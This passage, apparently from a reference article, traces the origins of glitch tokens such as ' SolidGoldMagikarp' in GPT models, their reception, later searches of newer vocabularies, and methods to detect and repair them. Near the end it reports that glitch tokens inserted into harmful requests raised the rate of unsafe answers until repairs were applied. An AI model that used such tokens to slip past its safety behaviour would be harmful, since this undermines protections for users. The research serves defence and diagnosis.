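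The same mismatch helps explain why GPT-2 XL did much better than the larger GPT-J in Rumbelow and Watkins's copying test. They had wondered whether closeness to the centre made a token harder to repeat, and a commenter blamed GPT-J's untied tables. GPT-2 small was trained on the same text as GPT-2 XL but did about as badly as GPT-J, though it was also weaker at copying ordinary words.

Land and Bartolo confirmed " SolidGoldMagikarp" as undertrained in GPT-J and Phi-2, but not in GPT-2. Their GPT-2 examples are fragments such as "InstoreAndOnline", "reportprint" and " RandomRedditor". They chose these examples by hand, but the pattern matches the distances. GPT-2 seems to have seen " SolidGoldMagikarp" often enough in training to avoid the worst failures, so the original WebText probably contained pages with this name that OpenWebText lacks. This supports, but does not prove, Gwern's assumption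 that OpenAI used one dataset for both the tokenizer and the model. Lao Mein also thinks it unlikely that OpenAI excluded most glitch tokens from the training data.

The control characters on the glitch list need a different explanation, because they were in the vocabulary from the start, regardless of how rare they were. Land and Bartolo found that every ASCII control character except the newline seems untrained in GPT-2, including the tab and the carriage return. OpenAI probably stripped or replaced them when it cleaned the training text, but users' prompts can still contain them.

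A single document can be enough to create undertrained tokens, as happened with the code model StarCoder2. Its developers published the text its tokenizer was trained on, so Land and Bartolo could trace these tokens to their sources. Several came from one document that repeated a long run of "Lorem ipsum" filler to show how long a Java variable name can be. Others, such as "Ostschwizertütsch", came from Swiss German dialects in a list of solutions to a Wordle game.

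### Measurements from 2026

*Measuring Affinity between Attention-Head Weight Subspaces via the Projection Kernel* (Yamagiwa, Takase and Shimodaira, 2026) supports the link with rare training, finding that many of the 141 glitch tokens never occur in OpenWebText. In GPT-2 small, these tokens tend to have unusually long output rows, so a search for short rows, which works well on untied models, would miss them.

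Zhang, Tong and colleagues (2026), in *How Many Bytes Has a BPE Model Seen?*, examined four recent open models, including Qwen3.8-27B. In all four, the rows for the 13 bytes that UTF-8 never uses still had their initial length, while the rows for all other bytes above the ASCII range had lengths typical of frequent tokens. In Qwen3.8-27B, unused rows had a length of about 0.23, compared with 0.93 for a typical token. Length separates trained tokens from untrained ones well, but it indicates frequency less precisely because it rises with frequency only up to a point, which differs between models. Zhang and colleagues therefore recommend it only for order-of-magnitude estimates of frequency.

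A low output probability is not enough to make a token a glitch token. *Rare Event Estimation via Iterative Unalignment* (2026) gives reference values for how likely GPT-2 small is to produce particular tokens.

| Token | Probability |
|---|---|
| " RandomRedditor" | 3.4 in a billion |
| "GoldMagikarp" | 7.1 in a billion |
| " volunte" | 8.3 in a billion |
| "Layout" | 5,441 in a billion |

The token " volunte" is almost as improbable as "GoldMagikarp", yet Lao Mein found that it did not glitch. GPT-2 almost never outputs it, because " volunteer" has its own token, but misspellings and unusual forms may provide enough examples for the model to learn what it means.

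## How the post was received and what followed

### Reactions on LessWrong

The third post attracted far less attention than the first. Raemon and CronoDAS's index page lists it with 91 points from reader votes, against 683 for the first. Lao Mein's two posts from 2024 have fewer than 40 points each, although they traced several strings that Watkins and Rumbelow could not. Readers who played the games or recognised the usernames joined the search and supplied several of the answers. One member of r/counting made a detailed video about the tokens' origins, which Watkins and Rumbelow added to *SolidGoldMagikarp III*.

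Eliezer Yudkowsky, the AI safety researcher who founded LessWrong, praised the first post in its comments, though he said he had not examined the work in depth. He liked that Rumbelow and Watkins had used technical tools to find anomalies inside a model and then matched them to odd outward behaviour. He called this at least the beginnings of a "security mindset", the habit of looking for ways a system breaks instead of imagining how it will work well. LessWrong's curators quoted his comment when they selected the post for wider attention.

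Other readers doubted the post deserved its score. One could not see why it was the tenth most popular post in the site's history, and thought Yudkowsky meant only that people should do much more work of this kind. Another called the effect uninteresting and attributed it to hubness, citing a music search system that kept returning the same Joni Mitchell song. Hubness helps explain how the strings were noticed, but not why the models could not repeat them.

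Commenters also disagreed about whether to publish such failures at all. One suggested keeping them private until OpenAI or a regulator declared a model trustworthy, because OpenAI could not have patched examples it had never seen. Another saw no harm in showing how to break a model that was already public. OpenAI apparently patched ChatGPT nine days after the first post, so the worry about losing good test cases was realistic.

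In LessWrong's annual review, which looks back at posts at least a year old, one reviewer considered the mechanism understood and said the model had mapped the undertrained tokens to "more or less random features". The reviewer still valued the post for showing how alien a model can seem when an input is unlike its training data. A person who sees an unfamiliar symbol, the reviewer noted, does not respond with "You are a banana". The reviewer admitted that this comparison may be unfair, because people can break a symbol into lines and shapes, while a model receives a token whole, and also warned that the effect looks unsurprising only in hindsight.

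The reviewer was too optimistic in believing that newer models had mostly or entirely lost the problem. *GlitchPatch* (Tang, Qi and colleagues, 2026) cites reports of glitches in GPT-5 and Claude Opus 5. It also cites one for GPT-6, but that is a user's bug report about endless repetition, which could have another cause.

### Press and video coverage

Vice's *ChatGPT Can Be Broken by Entering These Strange Words* combines interviews with a small test. ChatGPT could repeat "TheNitroFan" but answered "182" to "TheNitromeFan", even when the reporters did not add the token's leading space. The ordinary space between words probably supplied it. Futurism's *Forbidden Phrases* describes a test where ChatGPT treated "SolidGoldMagikarp" as "disperse" instead of "distribute".

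Vice's headline adds that nobody is sure why the strings break ChatGPT. Rumbelow did give the reporters the explanation about mismatched text collections, but said it did not account for all the weirdness. IFLScience's *Entering These Unspeakable Words Makes ChatGPT Act Strangely, Researchers Find* quotes the same explanation and the researchers' admission that they had no good argument for why the tokens cluster near the centre.

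Vice also reached the Redditor TheNitromeFan, who found it amusing that a single word could trip up a supposedly near-perfect AI. TheNitromeFan was more surprised by how many friends and strangers got in touch about it. Watkins said the counters had "accidentally counted themselves into a kind of immortality", and hoped the episode would persuade people to slow AI development down. OpenAI did not respond to Vice's request for comment.

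Two readers of the third post said they had found it through a video by Numberphile, a YouTube channel about mathematics. They may have meant its sister channel, Computerphile. In Computerphile's video *Glitch Tokens*, Rob Miles, who makes videos about AI safety, discusses the anomalous tokens.

### Watkins's work on " petertodd" and " Leilan"

Watkins then studied what GPT-3 wrote about two of the tokens, first in *The ' petertodd' phenomenon* on 15 April 2023. Raemon and CronoDAS list that post with 192 points, about twice as many as the third post. A second long post, on 22 January 2024, covered the last days of public access to the GPT-3 models. Outside LessWrong, the essay *The Mystery of Peter Todd* tells the story alongside that of Sydney, the persona of Microsoft's Bing chatbot that alarmed users in February 2023, the month the third post appeared.

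Prompts containing " petertodd" often produced text about gods and other superhuman beings. GPT-3 tended to present " Leilan", the fire goddess from Puzzle & Dragons, as a moon goddess who protects the Earth, and ChatGPT did the same before the patch. In *SolidGoldMagikarp III*, Watkins and Rumbelow suggested two sources for the change. One is fan fiction in which Leilan and the angel Metatron fight Satan. The other is Tell Leilan, an archaeological site in Syria, through which they found a link to the Mesopotamian goddess Ishtar. They wondered whether the model had learned two competing versions of the character.

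These links are about as weak as the one between "ーン" and the racehorse girl, because a search for any unusual name is likely to find something that seems related. The prompts also encouraged GPT-3 to make things up. In response to one, it wrote an interview with an imaginary creator of Leilan.

Other examples suggest that the models were filling a gap from the surrounding words. When a reader asked ChatGPT to repeat "There once was a Mechdragon from New Orleans", it wrote "person" in place of "Mechdragon". When asked in Japanese who Zeus was, using the glitch token "ゼウス", it introduced itself. Another reader pointed out that the question without the name can mean "Who are you?" Watkins and Rumbelow had seen ChatGPT write poems about itself when asked for one about " petertodd". When they left the subject blank, it asked for clarification or wrote clumsy verse about emptiness, so a glitch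 token does not behave exactly like missing text.

Readers of *The ' petertodd' phenomenon* disagreed about what the stories meant. One recognised " petertodd" as an inner oppressor familiar from psychological healing. Another objected that this humanised an accident of tokenization, and argued that a token with almost no training ends up in a basically random, and therefore extreme, position. This second reader proposed feeding random embeddings to Llama 65B or OPT 175B, whose weights researchers could inspect and alter, to see what the model would write. If random embeddings also produced demons and goddesses, the themes would have little to do with Peter Todd or Leilan.

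Results from GPT-2 give this objection some support. *An examination of GPT-2′s boring yet effective glitch* reports that certain tokens consistently led the model to produce nonsensical text about gaming, mythology and religion, across different prompts and model sizes. Mythology may therefore be a common result of confusing this family of models. The objection would be wrong if it meant that the models had learned nothing about " petertodd", because GPT-3 often connected the token with Bitcoin. But that connection shows only that GPT-3 had some exposure to the name, and does not explain why it wrote about gods.

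### Looking for traces in newer vocabularies

OpenAI gave GPT-4 and later versions of GPT-3.5 a new vocabulary of about 100,000 tokens, and readers soon searched it for new glitch tokens. The LessWrong user AdamYedidia named a 2023 post after one of them, "SmartyHeaderCode", which probably comes from Smarty, a template system for PHP websites. Martin Fell searched tokens 96,000 to 97,999 by hand, asking ChatGPT to repeat about 20 at a time. ChatGPT seemed unable to repeat " JSBracketAccess", and always turned "oralType" into "TemporalType", a name used in Java code. "oralType" is evidently a fragment token, like many on the original list. The search covered only about one-fiftieth of the vocabulary, so it is weak evidence of how common such tokens were.

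GPT-4 still misread " davidjl", one of the r/counting names. Willison records it reading the name as "jndl", "jspb" or "JDL". Watkins noted that GPT-4 could assemble the name when given it in pieces, so the difficulty lay in reading the single token. GPT-4's vocabulary was new, so the name had probably become a token a second time, from text that again included a lot of this user's activity.

*Anomalous Tokens in DeepSeek-V3 and r1* (Willison, January 2025) described a similar search of the 128,000-token vocabulary used by two models from the Chinese company DeepSeek. The basic test was to tell the model to repeat a string and nothing else. The models mistook " Nameeee" for an emoji or a mathematical expression. This method finds strings that a model misreads, but finding where they came from takes a separate search, as it did in 2023.

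#### Spam in GPT-4o's Chinese tokens

GPT-4o, which OpenAI released in May 2024, used another new vocabulary, roughly twice as large. *Cultural Fidelity in Large-Language Models* (2024) summarises a report by the journalist Zeyi Yang that many of its Chinese tokens came from spam, pornography and gambling. The vocabularies of GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 did not have this problem. GPT-4o's other Chinese tokens included "socialism with Chinese characteristics" and "People's Republic of China". Yang took these as a sign that much of the Chinese text came from state-controlled media.

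*Speculating LLMs' Chinese Training Data Pollution from Their Tokens* (2025) quantifies the problem. The researchers trained a language model to label suspicious tokens using their meaning and web search results for them, then applied it to OpenAI's vocabulary and those of 23 other models. OpenAI's was the worst, with more than 40% of its Chinese tokens of over two characters concerning pornography or gambling.

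The researchers then used token numbers to estimate how common the underlying material was, since BPE adds frequent strings first. After trying the method on two public text collections, C4 and the Pile, they applied it to GPT-4o and estimated that about 0.5% of the web pages in its training data related to one adult film performer.

That figure assumes that the text used to build the vocabulary resembles the training text. Maxwell and Gwern disagreed about the same assumption for GPT-2. If OpenAI removed spam after building the vocabulary, GPT-4o may have trained on far less of it. A LessWrong commenter thought this likely, reasoning that researchers who extract memorised passages from OpenAI's models would otherwise have found much more Chinese spam. The estimates in *Data Mixture Inference* likewise describe the text used to build the vocabulary, not the text the model was later trained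 on.

#### What gpt-oss showed about training

OpenAI's gpt-oss models, released in 2025, allowed a more direct test because anyone can download their weights. In its documentation, *gpt-oss*, OpenAI says the vocabulary extends GPT-4o's and has 201,088 tokens. It describes the training data only as text focused on science, coding and general knowledge.

Finke (2025), in *What GPT-oss leaks about OpenAI's training data*, ranked the tokens by the length of their embeddings. Tokens that never occur in training should have short embeddings, yet many of the longest non-English ones belonged to Chinese tokens advertising gambling and pornography. Finke then asked five OpenAI models, including GPT-5, to translate the Chinese tokens with the longest embeddings, four times each. Claude 4, an Anthropic model used as a control, always translated them correctly.

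GPT-5 translated 18 of the 49 tokens in the published results correctly every time, and never translated 19 of them correctly. All five models recognised the name of a Chinese nationalist website about military affairs, but none could translate a phrase meaning "Color Entertainment Lottery". A model that receives a phrase as one token cannot work out its meaning from the characters, so repeated correct translations are good evidence that the token occurred in the training data. Failure is weaker evidence that the token was absent, because a model may not learn a token's meaning from a few occurrences.

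Finke concluded that GPT-5 had trained on phrases from adult websites. It need not have trained on the websites themselves, since the phrases could have come from GitHub, which hosts both spam and lists of phrases for moderators to block. The models did better on phrases with more GitHub search results, with a moderate correlation of 0.448. A commenter objected that embedding length reflects many factors besides frequency, including whether the input and output tables are tied. This weakens the ranking by length, but the translation test does not depend on it.

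### Finding and repairing glitch tokens

Researchers have also looked for ways to find glitch tokens without relying on patterns in their embeddings. Wu, Gao and colleagues (2026), in *GlitchMiner*, use entropy, a measure of how undecided a model is about its next token:

*H* = −Σ *p* log *p*

Here *p* is the probability of each possible next token, and the sum runs over the whole vocabulary. *H* is 0 if the model gives one token all the probability, and it rises as the probability spreads over more tokens. GlitchMiner starts from one token, uses the model's gradients to estimate which tokens with similar embeddings would raise the entropy, and moves the search towards them. In tests on ten models from five families, it found glitch tokens more accurately and with fewer queries than earlier methods. Entropy is still an indirect sign, because a model that replaces one string with another,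 as ChatGPT did with "distribute", could have low entropy if it gives the wrong string a high probability.

Earlier repair methods required changes inside the model. GlitchProber corrects the model's internal signals as it runs, and GlitchEdit rewrites the embeddings of the affected tokens. *GlitchCleaner* (Fan, Li and Li, 2026) adds a small set of extra weights that switches on only when needed, and reports repairing 86.88% of glitch tokens on average.

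GlitchPatch changes the model's input without changing the model. Whenever a known glitch token appears, the program replaces it with ordinary tokens that spell the same string. The same method let GPT-4 read " davidjl" in pieces. Tang and colleagues had first tried deleting the merges that create glitch tokens. In Qwen3.8-27B, this repaired 40.73% of the glitch tokens but broke 6.48% of the normal ones, which left more faulty tokens than before. For example, removing "rastructure" also prevented the tokenizer from building "Infrastructure".

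They therefore search for the best replacement for each glitch token separately, test it on several prompts, and store it in a table. All other tokens pass through unchanged, so normal tokens cannot get worse. Across ten models, the share of the vocabulary that failed their tests fell from 14.88% to 2.27%.

| Method | What it changes | Glitch tokens repaired, average of ten models |
|---|---|---|
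| GlitchProber | Internal signals | 24.63% |
| GlitchEdit | Embeddings | 58.39% |
| GlitchCleaner | Added weights | 70.73% |
| GlitchPatch | Input tokens | 85.10% |

GlitchCleaner scored lower here than in its own paper, which suggests that results depend heavily on the choice of models and tests. Tang and colleagues also define glitch tokens very broadly. They count a token if the model fails to repeat it, spell it or count its characters, so Llama 3.1 8B has 22,026 of them. Land and Bartolo's narrower test confirmed at most a few hundred in any of the models discussed above. When Tang and colleagues counted only failures to repeat, GlitchPatch still repaired 82.2%.

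The repairs also helped with more practical tasks, raising average accuracy across five models from 45.2% to 67.8% on question, copying and code tasks that contained glitch tokens. They reduced the share of unsafe answers from 23.4% to 6.1% when the researchers inserted glitch tokens into harmful requests.

In Qwen3.8-27B, 5% of the glitch tokens have no replacement because they are single bytes or other short units that the program cannot divide into normal tokens. Developers must also rebuild the table whenever they change the model or its vocabulary. Building it took between about 20 minutes and two hours on eight data-centre processors.
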